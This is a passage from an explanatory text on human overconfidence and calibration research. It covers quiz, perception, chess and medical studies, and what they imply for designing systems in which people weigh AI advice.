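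Another reason for caution about the near-zero averages is that they are compatible with substantial errors in both directions. Moore and Healy point out that a random sample of questions contains some very easy ones, on which people tend to underrate themselves, and this can cancel out overconfidence on the hard ones. They add that people have better information about their own performance in a familiar domain, which would reduce both errors there.

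Some evidence of overconfidence holds up despite the dispute. People are strongly overconfident when they give ranges. They are also overconfident on randomly selected two-choice questions about subjects where their impressions are poor guides. But the evidence doesn't support a fixed amount of overconfidence that a designer could look up and subtract.

The critics showed that selected questions make sensible people look overconfident. This also matters for AI assistance, because the cases that people judge at work are often selected. If a hospital lets software settle the routine scans and sends the rest to a radiologist, she gets unusually hard ones, with many exceptions to the cues she learned on the full range. Her confidence may have been accurate before the software arrived and too high afterwards, even though she hasn't changed. This is another reason to test her on the cases she will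 receive.

### Errors about oneself and errors about others

On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their performance but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain both patterns with one assumption, that people have imperfect information about themselves and even worse information about everyone else.

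Before taking a ten-question quiz, a student expects everybody, herself included, to score 5. Afterwards, she has an impression of her own score that is right on average but imprecise, so her best estimate lies between that impression and the 5 she expected. Suppose she gives the impression a weight of 80%.

Her impression is also evidence about the others' scores, because a quiz that she found hard was probably hard for them too. This evidence is weaker, since she may have been unlucky or may not know the topic. Suppose she gives it a weight of 50% when she estimates someone else's score. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives these weights if the variance is 5 for the quiz's difficulty, 3 for differences between people and 2 for the error in her impression. The weight for her own score is (5 + 3)/10, and the weight for another person's is 5/10.

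If everyone gets the same score and her impression is correct, her estimates are as follows:

| Everyone's real score | Her estimate of her own score | Her estimate of another's score | Error about herself | Where she places herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard quiz) | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.0 | 0.8 too high | 1.2 below the other person |
| 8 (easy quiz) | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5 | 0.6 too low | 0.9 above the other person |

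The quiz-taker handles poor information sensibly on both quizzes. She isn't being vain on the easy one or timid on the hard one, and only someone who knows the real scores can see her errors.

Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student took 18 ten-question quizzes on subjects such as geography, movies and sports. Six were easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly selected earlier participant by assigning a probability to every score from 0 to 10, and a proper scoring rule rewarded them for honesty. The researchers measured overplacement by subtracting the real difference between the two scores from the difference the student expected, so that students who really were better didn't count as overplacing themselves just for expecting a higher score.

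| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 |

Placement errors showed the opposite pattern, as the theory predicts. Students ranked themselves too high on easy quizzes and too low on hard ones. They learned their own score and the other person's after every quiz, but their errors in estimating their own scores did not steadily shrink. The theory explains this too, because even people who make reasonable use of what they know can't learn from feedback on the last quiz how hard the next one will be.

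The same pull towards prior expectations appears outside quizzes. In research that Moore and Healy review, people overestimated their control over events when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot. They also tended to overestimate small risks, such as dying in the coming year, and how long short tasks would take.

The theory explains little about when people will be overprecise, as Moore and Healy acknowledge, but they found that overprecision makes the other two errors smaller. The example suggests why. If the student trusted her impression too much and gave it a weight of 95%, her estimate of her score on the hard quiz would fall from 1.8 to 1.2, which is closer to her true score.

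People who overestimate themselves can also tend to place themselves too high relative to others, even though the two errors move in opposite directions as tasks get easier. Krueger and Heck show this in *The End of Overconfidence* by simulating 5,000 cases in which estimates of oneself tracked true scores better than estimates of others did. Across all the cases, overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of 0.25, because both rise with a person's opinion of themselves. When the researchers averaged the estimates at each level of true score, the correlation was −0.98. The simulation included no motives, so finding this pattern in real people does not show that pride or modesty caused it.

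A designer should expect people to overestimate how often they are right on cases harder than they are used to, and to underestimate it on easier ones. Asking people to compare themselves with their colleagues will not reveal either error. A radiologist who says she is worse than most at reading an unusual kind of scan may still be right less often than she thinks.

### Looking for reasons to be right

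Moore and Healy's account concerns scores on batches of questions, but other researchers have studied how a person becomes confident in a single answer. Roughly, the person searches memory for relevant facts, settles on an answer, reviews the evidence for it and turns the resulting feeling into a number. Bias can enter at any of these steps.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, found evidence of bias in how people review possible answers. In one experiment, people wrote down reasons for and against each of two answers before they chose, and their calibration improved. In another, people chose first. Some then wrote a reason supporting their choice, some a reason against it, and some one of each. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of reasons on that side. Writing an opposing reason improved calibration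 somewhat, which suggests that people don't usually look for one.

This would also explain Oskamp's result. A long case history contains something to support almost any view of the man, so readers who formed a view after the first instalment could find more support for it in each later one. *From a Measure of Confidence to a Measure of the Level of Knowledge* (Defays, 2025) describes a related proposal, that after choosing an answer, people ask themselves whether someone with their knowledge could have picked the right one, and that hindsight makes them too ready to say yes.

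Designers should expect this kind of overconfidence when a person commits to an answer early and the file is long and open to interpretation, such as a psychiatric history, a fraud investigation or a job application with several references. It is less likely when the file is short and the person sees all of it before answering.

### Striking evidence and plentiful evidence

People also misjudge how much a piece of evidence is worth. Griffin and Tversky distinguish the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how far it can be trusted). A glowing letter of reference is strong evidence, but it carries little weight if the writer barely knows the candidate. Griffin and Tversky argue that people first form an impression from the strength of the evidence, then adjust too little for its weight.

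They tested this with a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time when spun. People saw the results of some spins and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. By Bayes's rule, only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters, because each extra head multiplies the odds that it does by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen both leave heads three ahead, so both give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.

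People's typical answer was about 85% for three heads out of three, and about 60% for ten out of seventeen. They were overconfident when the sample was small and lopsided, and underconfident when it was larger and nearly balanced.

Unlike a general-knowledge quiz, the experiment gives everyone the information needed to work out the right answer, so unfair questions can't explain the errors. It also offers an explanation for the result with the American states. A person may have a strong impression that one state has better schools, perhaps because it has famous universities, and pay too little attention to how poorly such impressions predict graduation rates.

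People are likely to be overconfident in this way when they have a few striking facts, such as a dramatic symptom, a brilliant interview or a short run of good results. Underconfidence is likely when many small indications point the same way. A doctor, for example, may give too little weight to a modest difference in a very large trial. An AI that draws on thousands of weak signals may be relying on the kind of evidence people undervalue.

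### Mistakes that nearly everyone makes

A feeling of confidence may reflect how consistently a person's thoughts favour an answer, whether or not the answer is true. Koriat developed this idea in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012). As Defays describes the model, a person who faces a question draws a few considerations from a much larger pool, chooses the answer that most of them favour, and is more confident the more those considerations agree. In this model, confidence is a judgement about whether another draw would lead to the same answer.

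People who share a culture or training draw from much the same pool of considerations. Suppose 70% of the considerations that come to mind about a question favour the wrong answer, as may be true when people are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. If everyone draws three considerations and chooses the answer that most of them favour, 78% of people will be wrong. All three considerations will agree for 44% of the people who are wrong, but for only 12.5% of those who are right, so the people who are wrong will feel surer on average.

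If the pool favoured the correct answer instead, the figures would be the same with "right" and "wrong" exchanged, and confidence would be a good guide. This is usual, because the common answer to an ordinary question is generally correct. The exceptions in Koriat's study of pairs were the items that most people got wrong. On those items, it was better to follow the less confident person.

Some evidence suggests that whether an answer is true affects confidence, beyond the effect of consistency. Defays cites an experiment by Tullis and Goldstone in which students who had given the same answer discussed it. Their confidence rose even when the shared answer was wrong, but it rose more when the answer was right. Discussion may bring out considerations that a quick private search would miss.

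Designers should expect confident mistakes on cases that look like something common but are not, such as a rare disease with the symptoms of a familiar one. A second person with the same training is likely to make the same mistake with the same confidence, so a system that treats agreement between two confident doctors as proof will miss these mistakes. An AI could help if it makes different mistakes, but it may share their misconceptions if people with the same training labelled the examples it learned from.

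### Changes that raise confidence without improving accuracy

These explanations are hard to test with ordinary questions, because anything that makes a question easier usually raises both accuracy and confidence. Some researchers therefore look for changes that shift confidence while accuracy stays the same or falls. Tulving found an early example in 1981. He showed people a series of pictures, then pairs of pictures, and asked which picture in each pair they had seen before. People chose more accurately but felt less sure when the wrong picture closely resembled the right one than when it resembled another picture from the series.

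*Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026) reviews more than 50 studies from the past 15 years in which people's confidence in visual judgements changed without a matching change in accuracy. In the largest group of experiments, researchers strengthened the whole display without making the choice easier. In one, people saw two overlapping striped patterns and judged which had the higher contrast. They were more confident when both patterns had high contrast than when both had low contrast, although the researchers had matched the two conditions for accuracy.

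One popular explanation, similar to the idea that people look only for reasons to be right, is that confidence depends only on the evidence for the chosen option. Rahnev finds that most of the evidence goes against this. If it were true, people judging which of two circles contains more dots should be more confident when the circles hold 100 and 99 dots than when they hold 100 and 80, because the higher of their two estimates tends to be larger when the counts are close. In experiments, they are less confident. In a comparison of 13 models of confidence, this one came 12th, 11th and 2nd across three experiments. The bias that appears when people answer knowledge questions may therefore not extend to judgements of what they see.

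Rahnev considers "variance neglect" the most promising explanation for most of these effects. It means people don't allow enough for changes in how noisy their impressions are. Suppose a radiologist judges scans by an internal signal that averages +1 when there is a tumour and −1 when there is none, with a standard deviation of 1. She says "tumour" if the signal is positive, and is right 84% of the time. She feels sure when the signal is above +2 or below −2, which happens on 16% of scans. A new display then doubles the averages to +2 and −2, and the noise to a standard deviation of 2. She is still right 84% of the time, but if she keeps her old thresholds, she will feel sure about 52% of scans.

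People adjust their thresholds when the noise changes a lot, but usually not by enough. Shekhar and Rahnev found the same effect in artificial neural networks. Three kinds of network were more confident when the display was stronger, even though their accuracy was the same, because their signals varied more. The case for variance neglect in people is less direct, because researchers can't inspect a person's internal signals as they can a network's.

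Confidence also depends on things other than the image. After an easy case, people are more confident about the next one, even if it involves a different task. Rahnev calls this "confidence leak". During training, Van Marcke and colleagues told participants at random that they were doing better or worse than others. This changed the participants' confidence in a later test but not their accuracy. Making the training easier or harder had the same effect. In memory studies, people expect to remember words in larger type better, although type size has almost no effect on recall. In two studies, adding a third option that was obviously wrong made people more confident in their choice between the other two, but in a different experiment people were less confident when there were more unlikely options.

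Several of these findings suggest ways an interface could distort confidence. A tool that sharpens images or raises their contrast could make readers more confident without helping them see more. In a worklist that mixes easy and difficult cases, confidence from the easy ones could carry over to the difficult ones, and a training course built from easy examples could leave people overconfident for months. These are extrapolations, since the experiments mostly used dots and stripes, and Rahnev notes that such effects are rare and often moderate in size. The effects can also reverse. In several experiments with arrays of coloured patches, people were less confident when the display was stronger, and studies of attention have found effects in both directions. Designers therefore can't predict from these experiments whether a particular change to a screen will raise or lower confidence, so they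 have to measure both confidence and accuracy before and after the change.

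## Judging whose confidence deserves weight

Measuring one person's calibration often takes a hundred answers or more. A designer setting up a new system rarely has that many, so it would help to know in advance whose confidence to trust. Skill, personality, profession and experience all seem like plausible guides, and psychologists have studied each.

### Skilled and unskilled people

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested whether the least skilled overestimate themselves most, the claim now known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. They gave Cornell students tests of humour, logic and grammar. The students estimated their percentile rank among their classmates, from 0 (bottom) to 99 (top). On the logic and grammar tests, they also estimated how many of the 20 questions they had got right.

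| Group | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, bottom quarter | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Logic, top quarter | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar, bottom quarter | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| Grammar, top quarter | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |

Kruger and Dunning attribute this to a "dual burden". Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar breaks it, and for the same reason can't see that she has broken it. To test the idea, they invited the best and worst grammar students back to mark five classmates' tests. The best students' marks followed the real scores more closely (an average correlation of 0.66, against 0.37). After seeing their classmates' work, the best students also raised their estimates of their own rank, while the worst students did not lower theirs. In a final experiment, a short lesson in logic helped weak students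 recognise how badly they had done.

Critics reply that the same pattern can appear even if weak students have no special difficulty judging their own performance. Suppose that all students estimate their percentile by starting at 50, moving a fifth of the way towards the true figure, and adding 15 points out of a general belief that they are better than average. Individual guesses also vary at random, but these variations average out within each quarter of the class.

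| Quarter of the class | True percentile | Average guess | Error | Guess with 15 points added | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 42.5 | +30 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second | 37.5 | 47.5 | +10 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | 52.5 | −10 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 57.5 | −30 | 72.5 | −15 |

The guesses without the extra 15 points show regression to the mean. The guesses follow the true ranking only loosely, so people at either extreme place themselves closer to the middle. Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection and correctly answered that regression alone would make the top quarter err as much as the bottom quarter. But adding the same optimism to every guess makes the error large at the bottom and small at the top. On the humour test, students in the bottom quarter were at the 12th percentile and put themselves at the 58th, an error of 46 points, compared with 45 in the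 simulation.

*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested the dual burden more directly. The 151 participants, all university students or graduates, solved 48 visual puzzles that measured their skill. They then solved another 90, rating their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and estimated their rank and total score. The least skilled again overestimated themselves most. Because the researchers measured skill on separate puzzles, bad luck on the test can't explain much of this overestimation.

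In the ratings of single answers, by contrast, weak performers were less confident than strong ones. Both groups were about equally unsure when wrong, but strong performers were much surer when right. Weak performers' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well, but only as much as their lower accuracy would predict, and their M-ratio was no lower. This is good evidence against a special blindness in weak performers, at least on puzzles where people can often tell that they are guessing. Weak performers may still be overconfident, since someone who is right 55% of the time and reports 70% confidence is too confident, even if an expert reports 90%.

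*Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) offers a simpler explanation, that the Dunning–Kruger effect follows from the hard–easy effect, because a task that is easy for a skilled person is hard for an unskilled one. Researchers also disagree about whether weak performers suspect that their estimates are wrong. Miller and Geraci found that weak students overestimated their results but were less sure of their predictions than strong students were. *Unskilled and unaware* (2024) reports that the low performers with the worst estimates were the most confident in those estimates.

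Whatever the cause, people who are bad at a task tend to overestimate how they rank against others, so their opinion of their own ability is a poor basis for deciding when an AI should overrule them. Their confidence in single answers also deserves less weight than a skilled colleague's, because it is a weaker guide to whether the answer is right. But a designer needs to know who is skilled to use either fact. Anyone with enough marked answers to measure skill could also have collected confidence with each answer and measured calibration.

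### Personality

If overconfidence were a stable trait, one quick test would identify overconfident people, and a system could discount their confidence on every task. Binnendyk and Pennycook built a test for this purpose that shows people blurred pictures for a quarter of a second and asks, for example, whether each one was a chimpanzee or a baseball player. Hardly anyone can tell, so differences in confidence reflect people's general tendency to be confident more than their skill. Binnendyk and Pennycook concluded that some people consistently overestimate themselves.

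In *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, Li, Hale and Moore are more doubtful. In the earlier studies they review, correlations between overestimation on one task and on another ranged from 0.07 to about 0.5. In their own study, 381 baseball fans predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten visual puzzles and guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. The average correlation between tasks was 0.12 for overestimation and 0.10 for overplacement. Someone whose overestimation was one standard deviation above average on one task would therefore be expected to be only about an eighth of a standard deviation above average on another.

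Overprecision looked far more stable, with a correlation of 0.68, but the way it was measured weakens this result. Participants filled in a form estimating how everybody's scores were spread between 0 and 10, and the researchers compared that estimate with the real spread. Since the real spread was the same for everyone, participants could differ only in how wide they made their estimates. On average they made them too wide, which is the opposite of overprecision. The correlation may reflect a stable habit in how people fill in such forms. In two further studies, Li and colleagues measured overprecision with a distribution, a range, a rating scale and a bet, and the four measures agreed with one another less than they should if they all captured one trait.

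Part of the instability comes from the short tests. When 138 of the participants returned ten months later, the correlations between their old and new overconfidence scores on the same task ranged from 0.17 to 0.46. If two tests each correlate at only 0.3 with themselves, they can't be expected to correlate with each other at much more than 0.3, even if they measure the same trait. The correlation of 0.12 may therefore understate how general overestimation is. But a designer who screens staff with a ten-question test faces the same noise.

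The returning participants also took the blurred-picture test, which was meant to detect overconfidence. On average, they got 5.6 pictures out of ten right, a little better than guessing, but underestimated their score at 2.4, presumably because many of them counted a guess as a mistake.

People's confidence was more consistent across tasks than their overconfidence. Those who gave themselves high scores on one task tended to do so on others, which may be how colleagues acquire a reputation for being too sure of themselves. Whether their confidence was excessive depended on how well they did. Men in the first study ranked themselves higher than women did on all three tasks, but they also scored higher on two of them, so they overplaced themselves more than women only when guessing weights. Narcissism and open-mindedness predicted little, and their effects varied by task. These results would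 not justify discounting a doctor's confidence because of her manner or her answers to a personality questionnaire.

### Weather forecasters, doctors and political experts

How well people's confidence matches their accuracy seems to vary much more by profession than by personality. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, examined several years of rain forecasts from Chicago. When forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time, and their other probabilities were nearly as accurate. By then, American forecasters had been attaching probabilities to their rain forecasts for about a decade.

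In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 general internists four written cases based on real patients, two easier and two harder. On the easier cases, 55% of the diagnoses were right and average confidence was 7.2 out of 10. On the harder ones, under 6% were right and average confidence was still 6.4. The more confident the doctors were, the fewer additional tests they asked for.

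This comparison exaggerates the difference between weather forecasters and doctors. Murphy and Winkler analysed forecasts for ordinary days, most of them presumably routine, while Meyer and colleagues chose cases that included two nearly impossible ones. Choosing hard cases inflates overconfidence, and the doctors rated their confidence out of 10, which is not quite the same as giving a probability. But the choice of cases doesn't explain why the doctors' confidence fell by less than one point out of 10 when their accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points from the easier pair of cases to the harder pair. A system that sent only low-confidence cases for a second opinion would have missed many of the worst errors.

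Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, describe recent work by Al-Maghrabi and colleagues in which highly confident physicians made more diagnostic errors than less confident ones and spent less time considering rarer conditions. If this pattern is common, a clinic that settles disagreements by following its most confident doctor may be following the wrong one.

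Political experts did worse still. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly so happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not. Experts the media often consulted tended to be more overconfident than the rest. Thinking style was a better guide than credentials. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds were better calibrated than those who explained everything with one big theory.

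Gabriel and Bitsch (2026), in *Do opinion leaders know more?*, asked 2,022 Germans whether nine statements about farming were true or false and how confident they were. People who described themselves as opinion leaders on the subject were more confident than others but no more accurate. In a team that uses an AI, the member everyone consults may likewise have that role because of their confidence.

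### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein spent their careers on opposite sides of the argument about expert intuition. Kahneman studied its errors, and Klein studied fire commanders and nurses whose quick judgements saved lives. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions under which an expert's intuition deserves trust:

- The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict the outcome. A burning building gives off signs of an imminent collapse. The price of a share next year has no comparably dependable signs.
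- The expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

They also agreed that an expert's feeling of confidence can't replace these conditions, because people feel sure in irregular environments too.

Weather forecasters, doctors and political experts differ in how regular their subjects are and how reliably they learn whether they were right. Weather follows physical regularities, and a forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Many diseases also have dependable signs, but a doctor may never learn that her diagnosis was wrong, because the patient recovers anyway or goes to another hospital. Political experts forecast events with few close precedents and may wait years for the outcome, and by then they can usually find a reason to believe they were nearly right.

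The fit is weak evidence for the theory because these professions were already familiar examples when Kahneman and Klein wrote. Professions also differ in many ways besides regularity and feedback. Weather forecasters, for example, have computer models and good records of how often it rains, and their employer makes them state a number every day. A better test would be to choose an activity that clearly meets both conditions and measure whether the people who practise it are overconfident.

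### Chess players who know their ratings

In tournament chess, the rules never change, players learn the result of each game at once, and a public number, the Elo rating, summarises how well they have been playing. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, with an average of almost 19 years of tournament experience. The survey and a replication followed preregistered plans.

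Players stated their current official rating and the rating they thought would reflect their true ability. They also predicted their results in imaginary ten-game matches against opponents with various ratings. Young (2025) reports in a summary for the British Psychological Society that players generally knew their official ratings. About 29% thought their rating was accurate, 14% thought it was too high, and the rest thought it was too low.

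On average, players put their true ability 89 points above their rating. Under the standard Elo formula, someone with an advantage of 89 points expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−89/400)) = 0.625

of the available points, or about 6.3 out of 10, against an opponent with whom she should in fact draw level. The players' own match predictions were similar. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top-rated players were well calibrated.

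Some players who think they are underrated must be right, because ratings lag behind ability when players are improving. The researchers therefore checked the ratings again a year later. Only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed. If the claims had been right on average and the ratings had caught up, about half would have.

A year may be too short for an occasional player's rating to catch up with her true strength, though it is long enough for a regular player's. In a common version of the Elo system, a player gains 20 points multiplied by the difference between her actual and expected scores. A player who is 89 points better than her rating, facing opponents with the same official rating, gains about 2.5 points a game at first and needs about 25 games to close half the gap. If she plays ten games a year, her rating will still be far below her true strength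 at the follow-up. This could account for some of the failures, but it can't easily explain why low-rated players with long experience would be improving so much faster than their ratings show.

Players may also have understood "true ability" as their strength on a good day, without the blunders they make when tired. The match predictions count against this reading, because they were about results, which blunders affect. Those matches were imaginary, but Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked about real ones and paid for accurate forecasts. Chess players made informed guesses but still overestimated how well they would do relative to the others. Poker players, whose results depend more on luck and who know less about their opponents, did no better than random guesses with an upward bias. A remaining worry is that players who feel underrated may have been keener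 to answer Heck and colleagues' survey.

An earlier study suggests that the chess players' error may have been optimism about future results. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons (2013) followed members of a bridge club for two months. They predicted their results before each session and learned how they had done afterwards. They knew how good they were relative to the other members and remembered their past results without bias, but they kept predicting that they would do better than they did. The weaker players overestimated their results the most. Simons, who later worked on the chess study, concludes that weak players can make this error even if they know their standing, because they may simply expect the next session to go better.

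These results are consistent with Kahneman and Klein, whose conditions concern the quality of an expert's judgements about the task. Chess masters have excellent intuition about positions. But the studies show that people can acquire skill in a regular environment, with years of prompt feedback, and still overrate how well they will do.

These studies also don't show how well the players judge single decisions, because nobody asked a player how sure she was that a particular move was best. That question is closer to the one an AI assistant asks a doctor. The chess and bridge players were predicting their own success, while weather forecasters predict rain, in which they have no personal stake. That difference may explain why the forecasters are better calibrated. If so, a system might get a better estimate by asking a doctor how likely it is that the patient has pneumonia than by asking how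 good she is at diagnosing it. None of the studies here tested this directly.

### What a job title or years of experience can tell a designer

A job title is a better guide to how often a person is likely to be right than to how well calibrated they are, because most jobs combine judgements that get prompt feedback with others that don't. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. An emergency doctor sees within minutes whether a drug has raised a patient's blood pressure, but she seldom hears what happened to the patients she sent home. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms usually learns whether the women she recalled had cancer, but she may hear about a tumour she missed years later or not at all. Before relying on either doctor's confidence, a designer should find out how, and how soon, that doctor learns the outcome of the particular judgement the AI will support.

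Years of experience are a weaker guide. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Goldberg as evidence that experience does not always improve calibration. Psychologists in that study were no better than their hospital's secretaries at identifying patients with brain damage from a drawing test. Sanchez and Dunning (2018) found a "beginner's bubble", in which people new to a task start out cautious, become much too confident after a little practice, and only later improve enough to justify more of that confidence. In APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Sanchez suggests that the doctors least at risk are those with long experience and those fresh from medical school, who ask for help when they don't know something. She is extrapolating from laboratory tasks and surveys, but her suggestion gives designers a reason to check people again a few months into a new job.

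To correct someone's stated confidence, a system's designer has to compare it with outcomes on the kinds of case that person will judge, because job title and length of service don't show how large the correction should be. If the person's feedback differs between kinds of case, the designer needs to compare each kind separately. In jobs without good feedback, the designer first needs a way to collect outcomes. While a person's record is still short, the average for colleagues who have judged the same kind of case is a more defensible starting point than a figure from another profession.

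## How confidence errors change the use of AI advice

Correcting a doctor's confidence improves her decisions only if her confidence is the reason she turns down good advice. She may instead know how often she is right but think the AI is worse than it is. Or she may judge both fairly accurately and still stick to her own answer. In all three cases, the clinic's records would look the same, showing that she was wrong and overruled the AI when it was right.

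Designers need to distinguish four causes of poor use of AI advice. People can overrate themselves, underrate the AI, underrate themselves (which leads them to accept wrong advice), or judge both themselves and the AI correctly but combine those judgements badly. A remedy for one cause may not help with another, and can even make things worse.

### Advice from other people

Psychologists first studied this problem with human advisers. Their usual experiment is a judge-advisor system in which both parties estimate a quantity. The weight of the advice is how far the person moves from the first estimate, as a share of the distance to the adviser's:

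weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a nurse expects a patient to stay 4 days, a colleague says 8, and the nurse settles on 5, the nurse has moved 1 of the 4 days toward the colleague's estimate, so the weight on the advice is 25%. The formula is undefined when the two agree from the start, so it doesn't capture the change in confidence that agreement can bring. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* examines that change.

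Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, and called this egocentric discounting. It reduces accuracy because, according to *Seeking advice*, averaging the two estimates usually works best. How much accuracy falls depends on the adviser. Suppose the person's errors have a variance of 1, the adviser's errors are independent of them, neither tends to estimate too high or too low, and the person always gives advice a weight of 30%.

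| Variance of adviser's errors | Best weight | Variance with best weight | Variance with 30% weight | Variance if the person copies the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

Egocentric discounting means giving too much weight to one's own judgement and too little to advice. Someone who does this still gets most of the available benefit from an adviser as accurate as she is. But if the adviser is much more accurate, her errors have twice the variance they would have if she copied the advice. Egocentric discounting therefore matters most when the AI is very accurate.

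Adding advisers may not help much. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) cite research in which people gave others' opinions about the same total weight whether they received two, four or eight. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form a view of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. If this holds for machines, a few conspicuous mistakes in an AI's first week could lead people to underrate it for a long time.

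Researchers have explained egocentric discounting in several ways. People know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's, so their own seems better supported. They may also think they are better judges than the adviser. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that the habit is sensible caution, because trusting the wrong person outside the laboratory can have serious consequences.

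People don't always favour their own opinion over advice. According to *Context of advice*, how much they do depends heavily on the difficulty of the task, perhaps because difficulty affects confidence. For example, Gino and Moore asked people to estimate someone's weight from a photograph. People relied too little on advice when the photograph was clear and too much when it was blurry. This fits the finding that people rank themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones.

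### Seven artificial advisers

If people discount advice because they misjudge themselves or the adviser, telling them the facts should help. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 89 participants. On each trial, participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, marked the direction in which some of them drifted together, and estimated the chance that their answer was close enough to count as right. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction.

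Each participant completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers. The researchers based every adviser on the participant's own record. One adviser matched the participant in every respect, and each of the others differed in one way. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. Two were as accurate as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident and the other 20 points less confident. Of the last two, one had confidence that closely tracked its accuracy, and the other had confidence that did not track its accuracy at all.

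In the first experiment, 46 participants had to learn about the advisers from feedback. In the second, another 43 also saw both parties' accuracy, average confidence and discrimination on a screen before each adviser.

Zonca and colleagues compared the final answers with those of a Bayesian model. The model begins with no opinion about the participant or the adviser. After each trial it compares both answers with the truth and updates its estimates of how accurate each party is, how confident each tends to be, and how much that confidence means. On the next trial, it takes the two answers and two confidence ratings and works out which direction most probably produced them. It never sees the truth before it answers, so it uses only what the participant could know. (In the second experiment, it also had the adviser's figures from the start.)

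On average, advice raised accuracy from 42% to 51% in the first experiment and from 43% to 53% in the second. The shortfall against the model was largest with the best advisers:

| Adviser | Experiment | Gain over first answers | Shortfall against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | Feedback only | 16 points | 12 points |
| More accurate | Feedback and figures | 17 points | 10 points |
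| Confidence tracks accuracy | Feedback only | 11 points | 8 points |
| Confidence tracks accuracy | Feedback and figures | 15 points | 6 points |

With the more accurate adviser, participants scored 6 points below the adviser in the first experiment and 4 points below it in the second. They would have done better by copying all of its answers. The model scored about 6 points above the adviser in both experiments, so the participants' own judgements did contain useful information that the adviser's answers lacked.

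The average weight of advice was 36% in the first experiment and 35% in the second. It should have been about 50%, since the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. Participants gave more weight to more accurate advisers, but the increase was only about a third as large as the model's. They also gave extra weight to advisers who were more confident in general, even though those advisers were no more accurate. They made too little use of trial-to-trial changes in an adviser's confidence, but used changes in their own confidence almost as much as they should have.

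Ignorance explains little of this. Even in the first experiment, participants put their own accuracy at 55% and the advisers' at 56%, when the true figures were 46% and 45%. They overestimated both about equally and still favoured their own judgement. They also recognised which adviser was better than they were. They could not tell from feedback which adviser's confidence was informative. Participants in the second experiment could, but their overall use of advice was hardly any closer to the model's.

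These results count against the idea that people discount advice because they think they are better than the adviser. They also fit poorly with the idea that people are wary of being misled, since these advisers had no motives and their record was known, although people might still be cautious out of habit. People may still discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's, since these advisers gave none.

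Overconfidence still played a part in the second experiment. Participants had just seen their own accuracy, but their confidence in single answers averaged 63%, although they were right only 47% of the time. The gap was smaller than in the first experiment (69% against 46%) but still large. More overconfident participants gave advice less weight and responded less to the adviser's confidence. People can evidently know their overall success rate and fail to apply it to single answers.

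The model is probably too high a standard. It doesn't account for mental effort, and the researchers trained it on thousands of simulated judges produced by the same program as the advisers, so it had more information than any participant about how such advisers behave. The task also gave instant feedback, which many jobs don't. But too high a standard can't explain why people did worse than an adviser they knew was better.

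### People who know how weak they are

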